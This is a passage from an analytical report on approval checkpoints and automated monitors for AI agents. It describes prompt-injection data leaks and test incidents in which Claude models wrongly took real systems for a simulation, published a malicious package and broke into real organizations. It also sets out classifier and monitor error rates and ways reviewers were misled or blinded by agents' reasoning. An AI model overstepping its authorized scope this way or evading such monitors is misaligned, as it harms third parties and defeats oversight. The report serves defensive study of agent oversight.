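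Salesforce's fix blocked output to untrusted addresses, but similar flaws have since appeared. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded in April 2026 that another company, Capsule Security, had found ways to extract data through public forms from both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce and Microsoft have since issued patches.

### Agents that took the real internet for a simulation

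The most serious incidents in this group involved no attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations.

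The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in setting up the environment had left them connected. The run by Claude Mythos 5 is the best documented.

| Action number | What the model did |
|---|---|
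| 30 | Reached the real internet using credentials it had found in the exercise |
| 60–69 | Decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software |
| 81–82 | Noted that the registry seemed real and that a real upload would be wrong, then concluded that it was simulated |
| 85–560 | Looked for an email address, a phone number and money in order to open an account |
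| 1395–1450 | Published the package, which 15 outside systems installed |
| 1456–1560 | Used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database |
| 1685–1881 | Prepared a second package until the session ran out of time |

The models reasoned and acted without any human turns in between, so nobody approved individual actions. Nobody was monitoring the runs in real time either, and Anthropic had left off the safeguards it ships with its products to measure what the models could do. These incidents are therefore evidence about how a false premise can steer an agent, but not about how human approvers miss problems.

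An approver would have seen plenty that was suspicious. Anthropic says a human participant, seeing how far Mythos 5 went to open an account, would probably have realized that this was no longer an exercise. However, neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew about the connection, so an approver would have started from the same false premise as the model. Publishing a malicious package to a simulated registry is reasonable in a hacking exercise, and the proposed action looked the same whether the registry was real or simulated. To tell which it was, the approver would have needed evidence from outside the run, for example from checking the public registry on another computer.

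In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It thought the models had arguably been reasonable to believe what the prompt stated.

Anthropic revised this explanation in September, after a longer investigation that found a fourth incident. It still considered the faulty connection the immediate cause, but now also blamed the models' reasoning. It found that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

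The strongest evidence came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its tool calls one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognized new evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. The same model could read the evidence correctly without the accumulated context.

Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the upload, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that they might. By action 250, it did so in about 15%. Someone who questioned the model when its plan changed would have been much more likely to get a frank answer than someone who waited until it was ready to publish, more than 1,000 actions later.

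In another test, Anthropic replayed parts of the run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed it. An agent may likewise respect a refusal at first and then drift back to the original plan.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because its name was nearly the same as the fictional company's and the model could reach it. When Anthropic asked whether the model had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always conceded that the authorization did not cover them.

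The third model, an internal research model, had looked reassuring in July because it stopped once it recognized a real company. In September, Anthropic replayed the run from that point, and the model backed off within 10 actions only 5.5% of the time, so the result in the single recorded run was apparently luck.

These replays are limited because Anthropic used models to classify most of the answers, and because a model whose context is full of its own attacks may be more likely to continue than one starting afresh. But the results do not depend on taking the models' explanations at face value, which was the weakness of the July account.

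Anthropic also found that auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier's instructions permit. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning treated everything as simulated and the monitor then did too. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

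Anthropic's searches, though very large, don't show how often such incidents happen in ordinary use. The first covered 141,006 test runs and missed the fourth incident. The second covered about 481 million transcripts and found only the same four incidents, across seven runs. But most of those transcripts came from other kinds of work, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the models could have reached the internet.

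The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in a much narrower set of runs, 122 attempts at two hacking challenges in July 2026 (technical report, quoted in Willison, 2026). None of the agents' attempts against real people and organizations succeeded. As AISI's *Incident Report* explains, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters, so the count doesn't apply to agents doing routine work such as reconciling invoices.

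## Where agent frameworks and products place their checkpoints

An approval prompt before each consequential tool call would have missed EchoLeak. Developers can also put checkpoints at other stages, from when a user connects a tool to when someone reviews the finished work. A later checkpoint gives the reviewer more evidence, but by then more text has influenced the agent, and some damage may already have happened.

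### Seven places for a checkpoint

The earliest checkpoint comes when a user connects a tool. Someone adding an email service to an agent, for example, can decide whether to trust the provider before the agent has read anything from it. The service has not yet steered the agent, but the user can't know what it will do later. According to the protocol maintainers' blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), most applications treat installation as the sign of trust and make no finer distinctions.

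A checkpoint can also inspect text as it enters the context. Anthropic's Claude Code scans tool results and flags suspicious content before the model reads it. In the invoice case, such a scan might catch the vendor's note, though tool descriptions, saved memory and earlier results have already influenced the agent by the time of the scan. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar check in Google's browsing agent. It runs alongside the planning model, so the model may already be working from a hostile page when the check blocks the resulting action. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, lets developers check the user's request before the agent starts or while it runs. OpenAI advises waiting for the result if starting the agent before the check finishes would be too costly or risky.

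Claude Code's plan mode puts a checkpoint between research and action. The agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, and Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. Anything the agent read during its research may have steered the plan, and anything it reads afterwards can change how it carries out the plan. For example, if the agent had planned the invoice task before opening the vendor's note, the plan would have looked fine.

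Per-action approval comes later, when anything in the context may already have influenced the proposed tool call. Claude Code's manual mode works this way for most file edits, shell commands and network access.

Codex asks for approval when a command needs to reach outside the sandbox, for example to use the network. By then, as in the invoice case, the agent may already have taken steered actions inside the sandbox.

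A narrower check covers only outgoing data. It happens after a steered agent has found the data and chosen where to send it. When the model in Chrome writes a web address itself, Chrome allows only known public addresses, because an address can carry private information. Codex can limit network traffic to approved domains. Checking destinations would not have helped in the invoice case, since the auditor was a permitted recipient.

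After the task, a reviewer can look at the complete record, but any steering has already had its effects. Claude Code has a mode for people who prefer to review file changes afterwards, which is reasonable if they can undo them. Claude Code also uses a classifier to review the finished work of a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task. If the classifier finds a problem, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, but with a warning at the top, so this review also serves as an early check on text entering the main agent's context.

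One action can trigger several of these checks. For example, sending a file from Codex is a tool call, a sandbox crossing and a data transfer.

### What each system checks

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of 41 open-source applications and development kits that use the Model Context Protocol. The table relies on it for LangChain, whose agents run on its companion project LangGraph, and for Google's Agent Development Kit. The other rows rely mainly on the developers' own documentation.

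| System | Where the checkpoint sits | What triggers it | What the reviewer sees | Default | What passes unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Tool calls; also tool results, plans and subagents' reports | Most actions other than reads and edits in the working folder | Classifier: user's messages, project instructions and most tool calls, but no tool results | Classifier reviews | Most reads, edits in the working folder, commands under narrow allow-rules |
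| Codex | Sandbox boundary | Network access, edits outside the workspace, outside tools with side effects, new websites | Automated reviewer: the exact request and a short transcript with relevant tool results | User reviews; network off | Anything the sandbox and tool policy already allow |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Tool calls; optionally the user's input | Developer marks a tool as needing approval | The pending call, as the application presents it | No approval | Calls to unmarked tools |
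| LangChain/LangGraph | Tool calls | Developer adds a hook or an approval component | Whatever the developer includes | No approval | Every call, until the developer adds a check |
| Google's Agent Development Kit | Tool calls | Developer turns on the approval option | Whatever the developer includes | No approval | Every call, until the developer turns approval on |
| Chrome's browsing agent | Page text, each action, outgoing addresses | Every action goes to a critic model; sensitive sites, sign-ins, purchases and messages also go to the user | Critic: metadata about the action, no raw page text. User: a log of steps | Both checks are built in | Ordinary clicks and typing skip the user but not the critic |
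| Model Context Protocol | Tool calls (recommended) | Sensitive operations, as the application defines them | The tool's inputs | No enforcement | Whatever the application lets through |

These sources show where the checkpoints are and what happens by default, but not how often reviewers catch bad actions. Google described Chrome's design in December 2025, and the Codex documentation dates from May 2026, so details may have changed. Defaults can change quickly. In March 2026, for example, Claude Code still asked the user before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

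In the invoice case, Claude Code's current default would let the agent create report.csv in the working folder without review. The email would normally go to the classifier, which treats a restriction in the conversation as a reason to block. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so "summary totals only" would count as a restriction unless the harness had lost that message when summarizing the conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

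The classifier would still have to work out that the file broke the restriction. If the agent had typed the rows into the file, they would appear in an earlier tool call, which the classifier can read. If it had instead run a script to copy them, the classifier could read the script but not the rows. Even less is visible to the classifier with a feature called Code Mode, in which the agent writes a program that makes tool calls and the classifier reviews the program once instead of each call.

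By default, Codex asks the user to approve requests to cross the sandbox boundary, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Users can send these requests to an automated reviewer instead, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the same actions still need review. The automated reviewer sees relevant tool results, so it could notice the raw invoice rows, which Claude Code's classifier could not. It could also read the vendor's note, which might mislead it too.

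Both products limit how long an agent can keep trying after refusals, but these limits don't remove the text that steered it. In an interactive session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by another route, and its automated reviewer ends the turn after three consecutive refusals or ten among the last 50 reviews.

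### Approval is usually off in development kits

None of the 16 development kits that Yao and colleagues examined asks for approval by default. Seven have a dedicated approval option that developers can turn on, five have a general hook that lets developers run code before a call, and four have neither. This is partly deliberate, because kit makers expect developers to decide which actions need approval in their own products. But 16 of the 25 finished applications have no approval step by default either. Seven of the applications, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, prompt before ordinary calls to outside tools.

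The tools seldom make up for this. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of tools capable of irreversible actions have no confirmation step of their own. One database server requests confirmation through the application before deleting a database, but if the application can't pass the request on, the server deletes the database anyway. Another server's developer turned off its confirmation by default, expecting applications to prompt the user. If the application doesn't, the user gets no prompt at all.

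When Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval by default. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the figure to 47.5%. Both figures count every application equally, regardless of how many people use it, so they don't show what share of real calls runs without approval.

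Changing the applications' defaults would add most of the missing approval prompts. If every application prompted unless a tool's maker had labelled it read-only or non-destructive, only 5.4% of pairs would lack approval. But among sampled tools that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs that prompt the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. That increase is a serious drawback, given how quickly Anthropic's testers stopped noticing dangerous commands.

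### The Model Context Protocol's rules on trust and consent

The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification states that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This "must" is not formally binding because it is in lower case, and the specification makes such words binding only in capitals. According to the overview, the protocol also cannot enforce its security principles. The detailed rules for tools do use capitals, but they state only that a human SHOULD be able to deny a call. The November version, Model Context Protocol (2025), and the July 2026 revision both use this wording.

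The rule on trusting tools is firmer. A server can label a tool with annotations such as "read-only" or "destructive", but applications MUST treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server. Under the specification, a tool with no annotations counts as possibly destructive.

People involved in designing the protocol disagreed about whether untrusted labels were useful. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked how an application could use an untrusted label. Basil Hosmer argued that applications should ignore labels from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let each application's developers decide how much weight to give it. According to Yao and colleagues, the command-line version of Codex skips the approval prompt for a tool labelled both read-only and not destructive, so a false label could let a harmful call through.

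The rule also covers only what the application does with a label, so an untrusted description can still enter the context. Annotations give users little help, because in March 2026 no application displayed them in its approval prompts.

A label on one tool can't show how risky a combination of tools is. Searching email is fairly harmless alone, but not if the agent has also read hostile text and can send messages. One suggestion from Model Context Protocol is to label tools that return untrusted content. Once the agent used such a tool, the application could tighten approvals for the rest of the session. The checkpoint would then have a little of the history it needs to catch cumulative violations. A Model Context Protocol working group still lists how tool labels relate to human approval as an open question.

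### When a tool changes after the user has accepted it

The protocol does not require an application to ask the user for consent again when a tool's description changes. A server should notify the application when its list of tools changes, and the application then fetches the new list. The July 2026 revision limited these notices to applications that subscribe to them and let servers suggest how long an application may reuse a saved list. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no new consent requirement.

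Applications don't seem to ask for approval again when a tool starts accepting a wider range of inputs. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) surveyed eight applications, development kits and security scanners and found none that does, though they couldn't determine the behaviour of two. In one real example, a tool for running commands on the user's computer gained a parameter that lets the agent choose the command interpreter. Every old call still worked, so an ordinary compatibility check would have found nothing wrong. But a user who had approved the tool for one interpreter had not agreed to the others.

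They then compared 604 releases of 39 servers and found 580 changes that kept every old call valid, of which 412 widened what the agent could pass to the tool. At least 76 gave the agent new control over something consequential, such as where data goes or what an action affects. Such changes came mostly from a few servers, so the study shows that they happen but not how common they are across the protocol.

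Asking again after every change to a tool's parameters or description would have required 2,004 new approvals. Ameur and colleagues propose asking only when the parameters accept something new, which would have required 645. Their rule ignores changes that affect only the description, which account for 807 of the 2,004. In the earlier quarterly report example, the outside firm rewrote only its tool's description, so the user would not get a new request under this rule either.

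The protocol's public registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, so it is little help in spotting such changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that 40.6% of servers with several registered versions had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier. About 4.2% had moved to a different host, and there was no mechanism for notifying applications that had already installed them. The study recommends asking for consent again when the host changes.

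### Who sets the rules

To study how users tell an agent what it may do, Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 permission systems proposed between 2024 and 2026 and classified how each one handles specifying, deriving and enforcing a policy. The user specifies the policy, for example by typing "send the auditor totals only", choosing "always" or "never" from a menu, or writing code. The system then derives an internal rule by copying the user's choice exactly, translating it in a fixed way or having a model interpret it. The system enforces that rule as the agent works, through ordinary code, a model or a question to the user.

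Five of the 21 systems take no explicit policy from the user and instead have a model predict one, typically from the user's request or the state of the agent's work. If that state includes hostile text, the text could steer the predicted policy as well as the agent, and the policy may then permit what the attacker wants.

Twelve of the proposals reduce the work of setting a policy, 11 give policies a formal basis, and 12 enforce them predictably, through fixed code or the user's own decision. None fully achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and most of the commercial agents did better on this point.

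The commercial agents were Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Michael and Roesner found that these products generally offered either frequent prompts or automated review that users could barely see or control. In Claude's chat application, they set the permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. Claude Cowork kept its access to a folder in old sessions, and users had no setting to withdraw it. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail without asking. Codex was more open about its automated review, which is off by default, but users could not choose which tools it covered.

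Michael and Roesner tested five products from two companies hands-on, but could not inspect the products' code. The Claude example is still a good reason not to assume that a setting does what its label suggests, or that a product works as its vendor's documentation describes.

### What to put in front of the reviewer

Amazon Web Services' (AWS) *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* argues that review becomes a formality when reviewers see a proposed action without the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. AWS gives no test results for this advice, but the user study by Hossain and colleagues supports part of it, since people approved fewer bad actions when they could see the instructions and history. The agent's reasoning is less reliable evidence, because it may repeat the false premise that steered the agent.

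The built-in confirmation step in Amazon Bedrock Agents, AWS's service for building agents, gives the application the function's name and parameter values to show the user in a yes-or-no question. A developer who follows the guidance has to add the rest of what it recommends.

To keep reviewers from approving actions by reflex, AWS recommends using fixed rules to decide which actions need a person's approval, because a model that has read the same hostile text as the agent might label a dangerous action low-risk, and the reviewer would never see it.

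AWS points out that with standing approvals, such as "don't ask again", users make their judgment when they grant permission rather than when the agent acts. It recommends limiting each approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource. A standing approval for emails to the auditor, for instance, would let the agent send report.csv without asking, whatever it had put in the file.

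## Tests of automated reviewers and monitors

An automated reviewer can check the thousandth request as carefully as the first. Claude Code's classifier was far better than people at blocking plainly dangerous commands. When the danger isn't visible in the command itself, how well a reviewer does depends on what else it reads.

Developers must decide how much of the agent's context to show an automated reviewer. The context contains evidence of where a request came from, but it also contains any text that steered the agent. That text may steer the reviewer too, since the reviewer is usually another language model. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have made different choices.

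| Reviewer | User's request | Earlier tool calls | Tool results | Agent's messages | Agent's hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Codex's Auto-review | Yes | Relevant ones | Relevant ones | Yes | No |

### Reading only a description of the action

Chrome's User Alignment Critic is a Gemini model that runs after the planning model chooses an action. As Parker describes it, the critic receives metadata about the action but no raw page text, and judges whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If the critic rejects the action, the planning model gets feedback and can try again, or hand control back to the user after repeated failures. A variant of the critic judges whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent opens it.

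This design keeps the text of a hostile page from reaching the critic directly. The page can still affect what the critic reads, because the planning model read the page before choosing the action that the metadata describes. Suppose a user asks for a plain white T-shirt, and a false product description leads the agent to an overpriced one. Adding a T-shirt to the cart serves the stated goal, so the critic would need the price and an estimate of what the shirt should cost in order to object.

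Parker concedes that the critic has less context than the planning model but argues that it has a simpler job. Google automatically generates malicious test sites and measures how often their attacks succeed, but Parker gives no error rates for the critic.

### Reading the user's messages and the agent's calls

Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and every tool call it needs to judge. Anthropic removes tool results because hostile text usually enters through them. It also removes the agent's own prose, which could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier.

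Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs the missing text, because an action such as sending secret credentials to an outside address conflicts with the user's request whatever prompted it. This works well for violations that are visible from the request and the action alone. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked it.

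The argument is weaker in the invoice example, where the user did ask for an email to that auditor. Suppose the agent attaches a file called totals.csv that was already in the folder. Only the tool result from opening the file shows whether it contains totals or raw rows. With tool results hidden, the classifier sees the same input in both cases, so its error rates on them must sum to at least 1.

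Anthropic tested a version that could read tool results and the agent's messages. It performed worse on overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. In principle, more evidence cannot raise the lowest achievable error, but a real model may use a long transcript badly. A version that was given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

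The classifier works in two stages. The first, instructed to err on the side of blocking, gives a quick yes or no. If the first stage flags the action, the second rereads the same text and reasons before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Stages used | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
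|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

For overeager actions, the false-alarm and miss rates sum to about 0.15 with the first stage alone and 0.17 with both, so the second stage mainly reduces false alarms at the expense of more misses. This tradeoff makes sense when bad actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, the first stage alone would block about 91 good actions for each bad one it stopped, compared with about five for both stages together.

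The 17% figure comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. It leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which are probably harder for a classifier to catch too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might respond by overwriting the project's history. The classifier would treat the request as permission to do that. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every change made the classifier worse overall. Anthropic calls the classifier a substantial improvement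 over no checks but arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Delegation makes it harder to judge whether the user consented to an action. When Claude Code's main agent gives a job to a subagent, its instruction appears in the subagent's transcript where the user's message would normally be. If the vendor's note had led the main agent to tell a subagent to email report.csv, the email would look like the user's request to a classifier that checked only the subagent. Claude Code therefore also runs the classifier at the point of delegation, when the instruction is still recognizable as the main agent's own choice, and can refuse the delegation.

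Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, still without generally showing it the agent's tool results. Anthropic now checks whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads code to it. It also gives the classifier the current state of the code repository before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work. This is a promising way around the trade-off, because the software can look up specific facts without passing on everything the agent has read. But someone has to know in advance which facts matter. For example, checking whether a repository is public would not reveal that an invoice file breaks a user's restriction.

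Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested some of these changes in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't report what happened to false alarms, so some of the improvement may come from a stricter classifier rather than one that is better at telling attacks from legitimate actions.

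Denials in ordinary use are poor evidence that a classifier is accurate. The payroll company Gusto reports a denial in about 10% of its auto mode sessions, which Anthropic presents as a sign that the classifier is useful. But a classifier that wrongly denied 0.4% of harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of denying at least one in a session of 26 harmless actions.

### Reading tool results as well

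Codex's Auto-review can see the evidence that auto mode leaves out. According to OpenAI, its reviewer reads a compact transcript that typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it seldom does. In the invoice case, it could read the raw rows, the vendor's note and the agent's explanation for sending the file.

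Trębacz and colleagues argue for a separate reviewer because the main agent, which OpenAI optimizes to finish tasks, may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Their reviewer used GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning. They found that more capable models better recognized both risk and what the user wanted.

They tested it mostly on synthetic cases, since dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own use.

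| Test | Share of harmful cases refused |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections: running remote code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injections: the above plus destructive deletion and data tampering | 90.2% |
| Hard set of MonitoringBench, a benchmark for agent monitors | 96.1% |

The headline 99.3% for prompt injection excludes the categories where the reviewer did worse. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed those cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. That may be right, but the score then depends considerably on what counts as harm. The 96.1% figure is also more generous than the others, because a harmful trajectory counted as caught if the reviewer would have refused at least one action in it.

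OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Its false alarm rate was 0.9% if the users were always right, but people approve many things they shouldn't, so some of those refusals may have been correct. The reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions, and Anthropic's auto mode missed 17%. These rates don't show which is better, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones.

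OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could write a request that looks benign. A steered agent might write such a request without hiding anything, if it sincerely repeats a false reason for the action and the tool results in the transcript support it.

### A comparison that Anthropic paid for

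One test has compared the two products directly. Anthropic commissioned it from Trajectory Labs and published the results when it made auto mode the default. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

| Agent | With automated reviewer | Without reviewer |
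|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 attacks succeeded against each | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The zeros are weak evidence for auto mode because the models had already resisted nearly everything without it. If the average of 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, which leaves almost nothing for a reviewer to improve. The test is more informative about Auto-review. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol fell by about 69% with the reviewer on, a real benefit but far less than the 99.3% in OpenAI's own test. The two figures measure different things. OpenAI gave its reviewer harmful requests to judge, whereas in a working product some harmful actions may never reach the reviewer because they don't require approval.

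The lack of any successful attempts also doesn't rule out risk. Each scenario appeared ten times, so the 720 attempts are not independent. Even with no successes across 72 scenarios, about 4% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

The comparison between companies has other limitations. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. Anthropic notes that every tested model therefore faced unfamiliar attacks. But in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, attacks that had beaten a resistant Claude model often worked on other companies' models, so developing the attacks against a Claude model could have made GPT-5.6 Sol look worse. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, without the safeguards in either company's browser extension, and OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks. OpenAI released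 a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results.

### Following the whole task

Reviewers that look at one action at a time can miss a cumulative violation even when every judgment is reasonable. Showing them a short history of earlier steps does not necessarily help.

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) compared several monitors on 72 recorded runs of a Claude Sonnet agent, 38 of which they had labelled as violations. In one monitor, Claude Haiku judged each action alone, and in another it was also given the three most recent actions. Their own monitor tracked the most sensitive data the agent had accessed, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible.

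| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms | Sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% | 1.11 |
| Claude Haiku, one action | 52.6% | 38.2% | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku, with three earlier actions | 57.9% | 47.1% | 0.89 |
| Running summary with predicted risk | 94.7% | 11.8% | 0.17 |

The short history led to two more detections and three more false alarms. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that it made the judge more likely to raise an alarm but no better at telling when one was warranted, although differences this small could easily be due to chance.

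Their own monitor predicts violations using a matrix P, which holds the probabilities that an agent moves from one risk level to another in a single step. They estimated these probabilities from 285 other runs. The chance of reaching a violation within h steps from level i is the entry for "violated" in row i of P^h. In communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest of five risk levels had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5% at every level. The monitor raised an alarm an average of 3.7 steps before the violation.

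Most of this success could come from knowing the type of task. Across all 357 runs, every communication task and 80% of data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 3% to 4% of other types of task. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task from the start would have detected 97% of violations with 12% false alarms, about the same as the monitor.

Violations were so common because of how they were labeled. The labels came mainly from fixed rules that the monitor also uses. Under those rules, an agent commits a violation whenever it has accessed sensitive data and then uses the network in a way that can't be undone, regardless of what it sends. In the invoice task, an agent that emailed only the totals would get the same label as one that emailed the raw rows. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that prediction works, and it doesn't show that a running summary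 can be used to tell good work from bad.

### Guards with their own memory

A monitor could also let a model decide which facts to keep. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ShadowMem, a guard that keeps notes separately from the agent. After each turn, a small model updates the notes with anything relevant to security, such as the user's original intent or a suspicious instruction. The same model then reads the notes and decides whether to approve the agent's proposed action. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for notes that help with later decisions as well as the current one, so it learns to keep details that become important only several steps later.

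The ShadowMem tests used banking and office-chat tasks from AgentDojo with five kinds of prompt injection. The table shows results for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a much older model that is easy to attack.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded, on average | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 62.2% |
| Trained judge reading the full trajectory | 5.4% | 51.4% |
| Untrained judge with notes | 0.0% | 5.4% |
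| Trained judge with trained notes | 0.7% | 59.5% |

The notes helped only after the guard was trained. The untrained guard stopped every attack, but it did so by stopping nearly all the useful work too. The trained guard let through fewer attacks than a judge that read everything, and it interfered less with ordinary tasks. That fits Anthropic's experience that a shorter transcript can be easier to judge. But the difference in ordinary tasks was only about three out of 37, and the training attacks were the same five kinds as the test attacks.

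The guard can also be steered through its own notes. In a separate test where the attacker was the user, the untrained guard recorded a false claim of prior approval as fact. The trained guard usually recorded such claims as warning signs. When Wang and colleagues let a strong attacker read the guard's notes and its reasons for refusing, 25.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 12.5% for an attacker who knew the design but couldn't read either. The successful attacks relied on false explanations that nothing in the trajectory contradicted. More history would not have helped, because the evidence needed to refute those explanations was outside the task.

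ShadowMem does not address attacks on the agent's stored memory, which Wang and colleagues excluded from their tests.

### Letting a program track the order of events

Language models can also lose track of when things happened. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, gave models lists of random observations and asked whether one event had occurred after another. Smaller models began to make more mistakes when the events were about ten steps apart, and did little better than guessing as the gap grew. The strongest models handled this simple rule even across 1,000 steps, but they also did worse when the rule combined several conditions. Models made more mistakes, too, when there were more rules to check or each step contained more detail.

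Their alternative, called TRAC, divides the work. A language model labels what happened at each step, and an ordinary program keeps track of the rule. Take the rule that an agent must not send a file until the user confirms, written:

¬send U confirm

Here ¬ means "not" and U means "until". After each step, the program rewrites the rule as whatever remains to be satisfied. If the user confirms, nothing remains, so the program marks the rule as satisfied. If the agent sends the file first, the program reports a violation. Otherwise the rule carries over unchanged, however many steps the wait takes.

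Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with model judges on logs from a delivery-planning problem, a cooking game and simulated science experiments. A small model that only labelled events for TRAC did better than the largest models judging whole logs. Giving the judges perfect labels did not reliably help, which suggests that their main difficulty was reasoning about the sequence of events.

TRAC can only be as accurate as its labels. In the invoice case, a program could easily enforce a rule against sending any file that contains raw rows, but a model would still have to recognize that report.csv contains them. Someone would also have to turn "summary totals only" into a formal rule before the agent began. The logs contained mistakes that agents made without hostile text, so the comparison doesn't show whether such text could mislead the labelling model.

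A predictive version of TRAC tries to intervene before a violation happens. It samples several ways the agent might continue over the next three steps and counts how many would break a rule. If two of five continuations did, the estimated risk would be 40%. When the risk passes a threshold, the system can sample new actions and pick the safest, remind the agent of the rule, or take the next action from a model instructed only to follow the rules. For every agent in every environment tested, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance.

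Unlike approval, prediction can change the agent's course before there is a bad action to refuse. In the invoice case, a warning might come when the agent starts copying rows. But simulating several continuations at every step requires extra computation, and Alamdari and colleagues didn't test the method on agents that hostile text had already steered.

### Auditing the record afterwards

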